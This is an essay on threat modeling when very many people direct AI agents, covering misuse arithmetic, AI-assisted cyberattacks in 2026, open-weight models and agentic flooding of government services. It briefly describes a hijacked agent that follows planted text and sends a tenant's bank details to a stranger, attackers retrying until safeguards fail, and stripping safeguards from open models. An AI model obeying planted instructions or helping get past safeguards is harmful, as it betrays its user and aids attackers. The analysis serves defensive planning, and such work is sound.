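# Threat modeling when billions of people direct their own AI agents

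## Who directs AI agents and what a threat model assumes

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out someone's instructions by taking actions with tools, such as browsing, filing forms or running code. An agent can contest a bill for someone, while a chatbot only explains how to do it. A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system, what or who would cause it, and which defenses would help. Most threat models for AI assume one dangerous model, one malicious user or a handful of businesses that deploy the technology. But agents now take instructions from tens of millions of separate people, and the companies that sell them hope to reach billions. With that many people, serious harm can happen without anyone intending it, and a threat model that covers only attackers will miss it.

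### The parties to one complaint

Suppose a tenant's heating has not worked for two weeks, and the tenant tells an agent to complain to the city's housing office. The agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and software that turns some of that text into actions. The model generates a request to search the tenant's email for the lease, and the software runs the search and returns the result to the model. The model then generates a request for the housing office's complaint page and drafts an entry for each field in the form. Depending on its settings, the agent either shows the tenant the draft or submits it straight away. A week later, it may check for a reply and send a reminder.

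The tenant is the end user. The provider is the company that runs the model behind the agent. The operator is a business that builds a product on the model and sets the terms for end users. Here it might be a company whose tenants' advice app restricts the agent to housing matters. The housing office is the receiving service, which is the website, office, court or person that receives the agent's requests. The landlord is a third party, who has a lot at stake but no say in what the agent does. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, OpenAI is both provider and operator of its "dots", which its *Introducing dots* describes as always-on agents with settings for permissions and for approving actions.

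A principal is a person or organization that an agent acts for and whose instructions it gives weight to. The tenant and the operator are principals, but the housing office is not. If the office requests a copy of the lease on its web page, the agent should treat the request as information about the form and decide, on the tenant's behalf, how to respond.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, identifies much the same parties but calls them the model developer, system deployer and user. It also treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the better it copes with the unexpected, and the longer it can work without supervision. By that measure, the complaint agent that submits without asking is more agentic than the one that waits for the tenant's approval,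 even if both run on the same model.

### The steps of a threat model

A threat model starts with what its author wants to protect. The housing office wants to answer genuine complaints in time, and it holds personal data that tenants would not want published. The next step is to list who or what could do damage: a rival who invents complaints about a landlord, a thief who wants the data, or more mail than the staff can read. Each needs a path to the office, and the obvious one is the public web form, which anyone with a browser can reach. To defend that path, the office could require a login, cap submissions from one address, or have a clerk phone the tenant before opening a case. Each defense has a drawback (a login shuts out some tenants who lack the right documents), and none closes the path completely. The last step is to write down the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it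 or add more protection.

What a threat model includes depends on whose it is. A provider worried about misuse of its AI model would list fraud and hacking, but could easily leave out a surge of honest complaints because it doesn't harm the provider.

Shavit and colleagues sorted problems with AI agents into failures, where the agent does its task badly or harmfully; vulnerabilities, where an attacker subverts the agent; and abuses, where someone uses the agent for a harmful purpose. An agent that competently does what an ordinary user asked doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

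### How many people let an assistant act

By reported counts, far more people chat with an AI system than let one act for them. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 29, 2026). Covering the same event, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported more than 35 million weekly users for OpenAI's agent products ChatGPT Work and Codex in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about three agent users for every hundred weekly users.

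The smaller number is growing quickly. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍* that OpenAI announced 10 million users for the same two products on July 21, nearly double the figure at the start of that month. If the two counts are comparable, use more than tripled in ten weeks. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of Codex by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues at OpenAI and universities, found that active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside the original audience of software developers. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, so there are more agents at work than people directing them.

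Meta's personal agent, Muse, is free. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada have set up accounts since Muse launched in August. Setting up an account is weaker evidence of adoption than weekly use, and one person may appear in both Meta's count and OpenAI's, so the two counts cannot be added to get a total number of users. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Meta would therefore earn more when its agents transact more.

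OpenAI at first offered dots only to paying customers. On December 2 it extended them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, as announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so a large group could now switch one on. Among OpenAI's examples is a dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought weeks ago, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. In that example, the idea of asking for a refund came from the agent. This matters to the service receiving the request, because many people who would never have written in will approve a request that is ready to send.

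The prediction that billions of people will direct AI agents has not yet come true. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in September to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", Newsroom America reported.

### What the agents can do

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Each tool is a single function that an agent can call, such as sending an email or clicking on a web page. Stein used a language model to sort the tools into those that read data, those that help an agent reason, and those that change something in the outside world. Human validators agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

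Action tools, the last kind, were 36% of published tools, and their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the period. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a whole web browser, were only 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads. This second comparison matters more to the housing office, because an agent with a browser can use any form that a person can, and the office does not have to build a connection for the agent or even know that it exists.

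The study is a better guide to what developers try than to what households do. Software work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, while office and administrative work, the category closest to filing a complaint, accounts for about 1% of downloads. One download may lead to thousands of uses or none. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 tool packages to download figures, and the count leaves out most connectors built into consumer chatbots. But developers' tools tend to appear before consumer chatbots offer similar ones. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI added their own to their chatbots in April and August 2025.

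### Four assumptions that weaken

A provider with only a few operators knows a lot about each of them. It has each operator's contract and billing address, and it can inspect how they use the service. Threat models for this situation can make assumptions that become less reliable with a very large number of principals.

One assumption is that harm has a culprit. Shavit and colleagues argued that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Blame is hard to divide because the developer, the deployer, the user and even the airline could each have stopped this, but the purchase that went wrong is easy to identify. Now suppose that 5,000 tenants' agents each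 file one accurate complaint in the first cold week of the year, and the backlog delays the response to a gas leak by a month at the office handling them. The essay *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, on the website of the security researcher Bruce Schneier, identifies cases like this as the main risk of agents, with millions or billions of them "each doing exactly what it's meant to". A legislator could still make providers answer for the total harm, as factories are made to answer for their pollution. But the tenants will have used several providers' agents, and each provider can reply that its own share would have done no damage. Shavit and colleagues acknowledged this limit by identifying a separate class of indirect impacts that a focus on individual harms may not address.

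Defenders also assume that they can see harm in a single request. A model asked to forge a lease can recognize the harm from the conversation alone, but the five-thousandth honest complaint to an office looks just like the first. A provider could count requests across its own users, but not across other providers' users. The office receives all the complaints but can't see the instructions behind them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) makes the general point that when many people and organizations control the agents in a system, there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system. In its example, two users' agents try to book the same lodging for the same date. Each request is harmless, and the conflict is visible only to someone who sees both.

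Services often plan their capacity on the unstated assumption that users act independently. In a hypothetical city of a million tenants, each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of complaining on a given day, so the housing office expects 1,000 complaints. If the tenants decide independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 32, and an office with staff for 1,100 complaints will fall short roughly once in three years. If every pair of tenants instead has a small correlation, ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of tenants. With ρ at 0.0001, too small to notice in any one pair, that factor is about 101. The standard deviation rises tenfold, to about 318, and days with 1,100 complaints become ordinary. Tenants' complaints were already correlated before agents existed, for example because of cold weather. Agents add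 a new cause since, as Stein notes, many of them run on the same underlying models and similar training makes their actions more alike. An update that made a popular model slightly more likely to suggest complaining would reach all of its users at once.

The last assumption is that a defender can identify an offender and remove it. Suspension hurts an operator that breaks a provider's terms, but a suspended user can often just open another account, and in a Sybil attack one actor poses as many users from the start. If the problem is a surge of honest requests, there is no offender to suspend. Even a low error rate also affects many people. If a provider reviews 10 million accounts and wrongly suspends one in a thousand, 10,000 innocent people lose their agents, some while a refund or a medical appointment is in progress.

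Each of these assumptions holds in some cases. When a tenant asks an agent to forge a lease, the tenant is the culprit and acts alone, the request reveals the wrongdoing, and the provider can close the tenant's account.

### Sorting the cases

Most cases can be sorted by whether the users mean harm and whether they act separately or together. One actor behind many accounts counts as acting together, because the traffic reaching the service looks like it comes from a crowd with a common plan. Agents that behave alike only because they share a model count as acting separately, because their users did not agree on a plan.

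| | Users act separately | Users act together |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary intent** | Thousands of tenants' agents each file a valid complaint in the same week, and the housing office cannot keep up (agentic flooding) | A tenants' union asks its members to have their agents complain on the same morning, to get the city's attention |
| **Malicious intent** | One tenant among millions has an agent forge a lease to support a false claim | A landlord's competitor files hundreds of invented complaints under different names (a Sybil attack) |

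The boundaries are unclear. A union may send the same complaints whether it wants the city's attention or wants to overload the office, and the office would have to guess which.

A hijacked agent still belongs to its user but follows an outsider's instructions, which it may have picked up from a web page or an email. For example, a tenant's agent might write the complaint about the heating that the tenant asked for, but also send the tenant's bank details to a stranger. This case fits neither row of the table, because the user's intent was ordinary and the outsider's was malicious. If the same planted text reaches thousands of agents, they will act together even though their users have never heard of one another.

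## Rare misuse in a very large population

A provider can refuse when a tenant asks an agent to forge a lease, or close the account afterwards. But a provider with a billion users can turn away almost everyone who means harm and still help cause some harm, because even a tiny share of a billion may be one person or more.

### The expected number of harmful events

Suppose that malicious users act separately and that each makes one attempt. The expected number of harmful events, E, is then

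E = N × m × h × s

where N is the number of users, m is the share with harmful intent, h is the share of those who get real help despite the safeguards, and s is the chance that the help turns a failure into a success. Take a billion users, of whom one in a million is malicious. That makes 1,000 people. If 1% of them get help, that is 10 people, and if 10% of those succeed because of it, there is one harmful event. The provider in this example stopped 99% of the people who meant harm.

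The last factor excludes anyone who would have succeeded without an agent. A practiced forger saves an hour by using one, but the landlord would have received the forged lease anyway.

If the expected number of events among a billion users is one, the chance of at least one event is about 63%. Each user's chance of causing an event averages one in a billion, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000, or about 37%. The answer is the same if all the risk lies with 1,000 people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Among 35 million users, roughly the weekly number for OpenAI's agent products, an average risk of one in a billion per user gives a 3.4% chance of at least one event. To get below 1% with a billion users, a provider would have to cut the average risk per user about a hundredfold.

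Nobody has good measurements of the three shares. If each could be ten times higher or lower than in the example, the expected number of events could be anywhere from 0.001 to 1,000. The formula is therefore a poor forecast, but it is more useful for comparing defenses, because halving any one factor halves the result whatever the others are.

It is easy to set h too low, because testers usually measure how often a safeguard fails per request, and a refused user can ask again. If a safeguard fails on 1% of requests, independently each time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. Attackers do retry, and Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said of older models that "you can just start a new session and try, try again" (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Agents also let one person attack many targets, so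 for fraud or hacking, E has to be multiplied by the number of attempts each person makes.

### Finding a thousand people among a billion

A provider might try to find the 1,000 malicious users and suspend them. Suppose it has a detector that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. Because innocent users outnumber malicious ones by about a million to one, the detector would flag 990 malicious users and 999,999 innocent ones. If the provider suspended everyone flagged, only about one in a thousand of the suspended users would be malicious.

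A second stage of review covers only the flagged accounts. In the table, each review correctly identifies 95% of the malicious users who reach it and wrongly identifies 1% of the innocent ones as malicious.

| | Malicious users still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| After one review | about 940 | about 10,000 | 9% |
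| After two reviews | about 893 | about 100 | 90% |

After two reviews, suspension is defensible, but the process has missed 107 of the original 1,000 malicious users. The figures also depend on the errors at each stage being independent. In practice, a crime novelist or a security researcher may look suspicious to every reviewer, so the later stages may remove far fewer false alarms.

A large company can afford the labor. At ten minutes per account, the first review takes about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for 83 people. If the detector runs every month, the provider needs about 1,000 reviewers, who will spend nearly all their time reading the private conversations of innocent people. AI could do much of this reading. In a report on detecting malicious agents, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) recommend AI that filters and ranks alerts for network security teams.

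The same report gives reasons to doubt that a provider could reach 99%. Malicious agents can vary their behavior and blend in with legitimate ones, and attackers already split their work between AI providers. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent against about 30 organizations, and it believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. But in an intrusion into Mexican government systems and water utilities that researchers discovered in February 2026, the attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither company could have seen the whole operation from its own records.

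A long attack gives the target's defenders many chances to notice it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which two models completed a simulated intrusion of 32 steps. If a defender has a 5% chance of noticing each step, the attacker completes all 32 unnoticed 19% of the time. At 10% per step, that falls to about 3%.

### People who mean well

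Screening for malice will miss people who cause harm by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member wants what is best for everyone and estimates the value of the step with some random error. The unilateralist's curse is that the member with the highest estimate in effect decides for the whole group, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

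If p is the chance that one member mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one of N members goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If errors follow a normal distribution and the step's true value is one standard deviation below zero, p is about 16%, and the chance that someone in a group of four acts is about 50%. With a billion members, there is still about a 63% chance that someone approves of a step six standard deviations below zero, which nearly everyone would recognize as terrible. Real errors may not follow a normal distribution that far out, and most people have no means of taking most dangerous steps.

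Agents could give more people the means to cause serious harm. The paper describes how Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Today an agent could find a supplier and fill in the shipping forms for someone with much less money. It could also warn the user, and good advice would stop most people from making a mistake like Austin's. But if a billion people consult the same model, their errors are no longer independent, so bad advice would mislead everyone considering such a plan.

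Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone should be more reluctant to do so when others could act too. In one of their models, a lone decision-maker should act if they estimate the action's value to be above zero. The threshold rises to about half a standard deviation with two people and to one standard deviation with four. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support the principle. The objection matters for agents because a model trained to discourage every unusual initiative would also discourage whistleblowers.

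### When one success is too many

Among a billion users, one extra engineered pandemic would justify redesigning an agent, though one extra forged lease would not. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but in any large population a few people would do it, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity, or for extortion. If everyone had the means, Bostrom argues, hundreds of people would probably each destroy at least one city.

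Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, no global authority can solve coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Civilization counts as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

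A weapon that is harder to make can be as dangerous as an easier one if it is more destructive. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions in that year, one success would be enough for a global catastrophe. Even a large improvement in safeguards can leave most of that danger in place. Safeguards that cut the expected number of such events from ten to one would lower the chance of at least one from near certainty to 63%.

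Bostrom's general remedy includes real-time surveillance of everyone, which is a very large sacrifice if the hypothesis is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies synthesize DNA to order instead of letting customers buy their own machines.

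### Reasons to expect less harm

The share of people who want to cause mass harm may be far below one in a million, but it is not zero. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Even at one in a hundred million, a billion users would include ten such people. Most people with this aim lack the skill to carry it out, but that protects others less than it used to. Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that technology has been changing the gap between what people know how to do and what they can do, and that AI is changing it faster.

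Lack of knowledge is seldom the only obstacle. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a model's instructions do not supply, so s is close to zero for that harm. An attack on a housing office's website needs no rare materials, and the target is already online, so s can be much higher. A provider therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of harm, because a single figure for "misuse" would average cases that differ by many orders of magnitude.

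The third reason for optimism is that defenders have agents too. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) used simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws. They found that increases in investment by both sides help the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

A simplified case shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with probability q, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × q × (1 − q). When both sides search a little and q is 10%, that average is 9 flaws. It rises to 25 when q is 50%, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%, because the defender then finds nearly everything the attacker finds.

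In that example, finding a flaw is the same as fixing it. But a city housing office that runs old software may take months to install a fix that already exists, and cheaper searching for flaws does not help the office until the fix is installed. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defenses are not yet reliable enough.

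### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Martin, the attackers used agentic offensive frameworks, programs that direct an AI model through the steps of an intrusion, which their developers had intended for testing defenses. Artex, the framework drawing the most attention, had reportedly been used in an attack on the European Commission the month before.

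The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that these attackers exploited, and judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. In the formula, the clearest increase was in the number of attempts per attacker. The NCSC added that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that the frameworks make so much noise on a network that defenders can easily detect them. Detection may become harder if developers start to design the frameworks for stealth.

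A case that Loui described suggests that attackers may also need less skill. An attacker asked an agent to find a way into a healthcare organization in Argentina, without explaining how. Johnson reports that within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. This is compatible with the NCSC's judgment because the technique is old and a typical attacker already knows it, although this attacker did not have to.

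The evidence of a rise is also recent. In early November, officials said experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws, according to Martin's earlier article, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, counts companies' reports of personal data breaches through unauthorized access. Companies filed 166 reports in April, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. *Double Trouble (2026)*, an article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, points out that the total since April, 2,094, already exceeded the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year.

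A fivefold rise in reports does not necessarily mean five times as many attacks. The Personal Information Protection Commission notes that a contractor and its client may both report the same incident. One attack can also expose many companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan (2026)* reports that a November 13 attack on KARTE, a service run by the company Plaid, caused breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each filed a report, that attack would produce more reports than the commission had received from April to mid-October. The same article cites a private survey that counted 52 breach cases in November at providers of cloud services for businesses, up from fewer than 10 a month until the summer.

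The link to AI is even weaker. *Double Trouble* reports only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI tools. The Japanese figures are good evidence that more companies lost data in October and attacks on shared suppliers became more common, but they do not show how many attackers used agents.

### What open-weight models change

The NCSC attributed the low cost of the autumn attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and run the model themselves. The company that trained it cannot suspend the user or read the requests, and a user with some skill can remove the model's safeguards. Resellers are a lesser problem. Their customers' requests still run on the provider's computers, but through the reseller's account, so the provider may not learn who is behind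 them.

In the formula, h stood for the share of malicious users who get past a provider's safeguards. Once a capable open model exists, h also has to include those who get help from that model. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 malicious users can run an open model, and half of them, or 100 people, get real help from it. The provider's safeguards fail for 1% of the other 800, which adds 8 people. With the same 10% chance of success, the expected number of events rises from 1 to 10.8. If the provider then makes its safeguards twice as good, the number falls only to 10.4.

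How much this matters for a given harm depends on how far open models trail the best hosted ones. An independent evaluation described in Lawfare compared Kimi 2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, with leading Anthropic and OpenAI models released one to two months earlier. Kimi was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at discovering and exploiting flaws. The UK AI Security Institute has since warned that open models could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

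A provider's safeguards still matter for anything that only the best hosted models can do. They delay the spread of that ability until an open model catches up, and meanwhile defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws. After that, protection has to come from elsewhere, such as the companies that synthesize DNA or a housing office that has updated the software behind its complaint form.

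## Harmless requests that overload the services receiving them

Enough honest complaints can overwhelm a housing office. Up-to-date software can keep most attackers out of its complaint form, but the form has to stay open to tenants with cold flats. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They count a chatbot with a tool such as web search as an agent, so the definition covers a tenant who pastes such a chatbot's text into the form as well as one whose agent submits it.

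### Friction as a hidden filter

In the simplest model, a person files a request when the benefit they expect is worth more to them than the time filing takes. Suppose a tenant has a 20% chance of winning $200 in compensation for a cold flat. The expected benefit is $40, so the tenant won't file if the forms take an evening they value at $60, but will file if an agent reduces the effort to $2 worth of their time.

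When filing a complaint gets easier, many more people across a city may do it. Suppose 10,000 tenants have a grievance, with expected benefits from filing that range evenly from $0 to $100, and each files if the benefit exceeds the effort. If filing takes $90 worth of effort, 1,000 of them file. At $45, 5,500 do, and at $5, 9,500 do. Stigma and habit also deter real people, but Schmitz and colleagues argue that this model often describes whole populations well. They cite Boston, where reports to the city rose by 33% after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

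The effort, or friction, includes learning the rules and whether one qualifies, completing forms, gathering documents and meeting deadlines, and the psychological strain of explaining the same problem to one official after another. An agent can reduce all of these. For example, it can read the tenancy rules, attach the lease, and send the third reminder while the tenant is at work. A writer in Computer Weekly estimated that appealing a council tax band, which sets a UK household's local property tax, takes one click and costs about 12p.

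Many services were never designed to handle full demand and have stayed within their budgets because friction limits requests. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) argues that states often make processes difficult on purpose to ration demand. This is a crude way to ration, since it stops weak claims but also strong ones from people who lack the time to pursue them. *When AI meets weaponized incompetence* (Beckett, 2026) describes the European Commission's system for requesting documents from the requester's side, with long silences, doubtful refusals and a web form that barely works. Beckett responded by starting to build an agent that files the requests.

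Friction also used to limit businesses that send requests in bulk. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) describes Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people whose clerk handles public records along with budgets and tax disputes. One data company, SmartProcure, used to send the town about one request a year and now sends one a quarter, while other companies' requests arrive monthly or more often. SmartProcure sends about 180,000 requests a year across the country, and a competitor, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. The companies turn the records into sales leads. The cost of the clerk's time is an externality, because it falls on taxpayers who had no say in the requests.

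### Why the strain comes suddenly

Suppose an office can close 100 cases a day on average. Cases arrive at random times and some take much longer than others, so a queue sometimes forms even when the office has spare capacity. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time a case spends in the office, in days, is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the office can close in a day and λ is the number that arrive.

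| Arrivals a day | Average time in the office | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 110 | keeps growing | grows by 10 a day |

An increase from 80 to 95 arrivals a day is less than 20%, but it quadruples the average time. Above 100 a day, the backlog never clears. After 250 working days at 110 arrivals a day, the office has 2,500 open cases. If arrivals then fall back to 95, the office can reduce the backlog by only 5 cases a day, so clearing it takes another two years. If the agent on each of the 2,500 cases sends a reminder every five weeks, the office also receives about 100 reminders a day.

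Requests that take longer to handle have the same effect as more requests. If each case takes 20% more time, capacity falls from 100 cases a day to about 83, and the average time from arrival to completion rises sixfold even if only 80 cases still arrive each day. Small increases in both can cause a permanent backlog. With 10% more requests that each take 15% longer, 88 cases arrive each day at an office that can close only 87.

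A senior caseworker for a UK Labour MP said that half of the office's emails now involve AI and that these take longer to read and handle, according to a Guardian report relayed in InternetUA's *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами* (2026).

Real cases often take months because they wait for documents and hearings, so the model is better at showing how delay grows than at predicting its length. It also explains why a service may have little trouble for years and then a great deal within a few months. Schmitz and colleagues note that many services operate close to capacity because of tight budgets, inefficiency or a legal duty to keep overheads low.

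### How researchers found 84 possible cases

Schmitz and colleagues searched for flooding in 12 countries and 13 areas of government, such as benefits, taxes and courts. For each country and area, a language model with web search proposed services that might be affected. It proposed 2,288, and a human reviewer kept 2,210. A model then gathered evidence on each service, and the result went through a separate critical review, for up to five rounds. The human reviewer checked every recommendation to include or remove a case.

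Each case needed a specific way in which AI could make the request easier to make, evidence that demand had changed accordingly, and a public statement from an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Only 84 services, fewer than 4% of the candidates, met all three criteria, and they came from 11 jurisdictions. The requirement for a public statement excluded the most candidates.

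Requests became more numerous in 60% of the 84 cases, more complex in 90%, and both in half of the cases. In the 34 cases where requests only became more complex, limiting their number would probably not have helped. Some submissions to German social courts, which hear disputes over welfare benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages.

In 87% of the cases, the cause was how easily language models produce legally sophisticated text. People still did most of the other steps by hand, and Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign of agents navigating government websites on their own. One explanation is that text generation is older and easier to use than agents. Another is that officials may miss agents that fill in forms, because they can recognize AI in a long letter but not in a form with six short fields. If the first explanation is right, most of the flooding so far comes from chatbots, and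 wider use of agents that also submit requests and follow up on them would add to it.

Most effects were moderate, such as overworked staff and calls for larger budgets. The more serious cases included lawsuits and objections to property tax valuations. In these cases, a successful filing is worth money or forces the office to act, and the difficulty of filing had kept the number of filings down.

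### Why the study cannot blame AI

The dataset contains only services where someone had already blamed AI. It has no comparison group of similar services that AI users left alone, and no measure of how many services the search missed. Only 25 of the 84 cases have request counts over time, and some of those counts began to rise before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Schmitz and colleagues therefore do not claim causation or estimate how common flooding is.

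InternetUA's *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says that volumes in most of the 84 cases were flat until 2022 and then rose. The dataset cannot support that claim because it has volume figures for only 25 cases.

Schmitz and colleagues reasonably argue that any other explanation would require many officials, in different countries and services, to have made the same mistake independently. But the mistakes might not be independent. Officials read the same news about AI, and those with a backlog have a reason to prefer an outside cause. In Australia, ministers defending new limits on freedom of information requests blamed AI bots, foreign actors and criminal gangs. The Nightly's *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack* reports that critics questioned the claim for lack of proof.

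In the German social courts, the size of the increase in cases depends on which figures one uses. Schmitz and colleagues cite a report that some of these courts largely attribute a 55% rise in their 2025 caseload to AI. State totals rose much less. The Berlin court received 23,265 new cases in 2025, up 15.6% and the most in six years, while Brandenburg's courts saw a rise of about 9%, according to Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Brandenburg (2026). In North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, new suits rose 9.3% to 66,308 (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026). The same courts received 89,384 new suits in 2018, before chatbots could have contributed.

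North Rhine-Westphalia's backlog grew by about 3,500 suits in 2025, after five years without a significant increase. The courts closed 62,755 suits, down from 66,029 in 2024. If they had closed as many as in 2024, new suits would have exceeded closures by only 279. So the backlog grew because of slower processing as well as higher demand. Longer AI-written submissions or a shortage of judges might have slowed the courts, but we can't tell which from the totals.

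One court in the state has so far coped with a surge in urgent applications. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) attributes the surge, which came especially in the second half of the year, largely to claimants' use of AI. The court's pending cases rose by only 4.4%, and the average case took 13.65 months, down from 14.8.

In the United Kingdom, complaints to the Housing Ombudsman, which handles disputes between tenants and landlords, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, InternetUA reports. AI could have contributed to the increase, as could a change in the rules or news coverage of bad housing. Freedman reports that claims to UK employment tribunals rose 39% in the year to March 2026, and that tribunals are now listing hearings for 2029. A worker with a strong case for unfair dismissal has to wait in the same queue, even if many of the new claims are weak.

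### When effort stops being informative

Friction also gives the reader of a request information. An employer who receives a cover letter written for one particular job can infer that the applicant cared enough to write it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) measured how that inference changed on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term remote work. In April 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a button that generated a cover letter from the job post, and employers could not see who had used it.

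The study covers more than 5 million letters for over 100,000 jobs across eight months. Cui and colleagues scored each letter on how closely its keywords matched the job post's, giving more weight to unusual words. They compared workers with and without access to the button, and estimated that using it made letters 1.31 standard deviations more tailored. Workers who had previously written the least tailored letters gained the most, so good and bad writers became harder to tell apart.

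After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 51.8%, although workers had used the button for only 16.8% of letters. Tailoring also became a weaker signal in letters written without the button, so careful writers lost some of the benefit of their effort because of what other applicants did. The comparison is between the site before and after the launch, so other tools may have contributed to the drop. OpenAI had released GPT-4, which could also write cover letters, only a month earlier.

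Employers began to rely more on workers' records on the site, and the correlation between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, which suggests that the market adapted. But they warn that the shift may favor established workers over newcomers, who have no record. A housing office has fewer ways to adapt, because it cannot ignore a complaint just because the tenant has never complained before.

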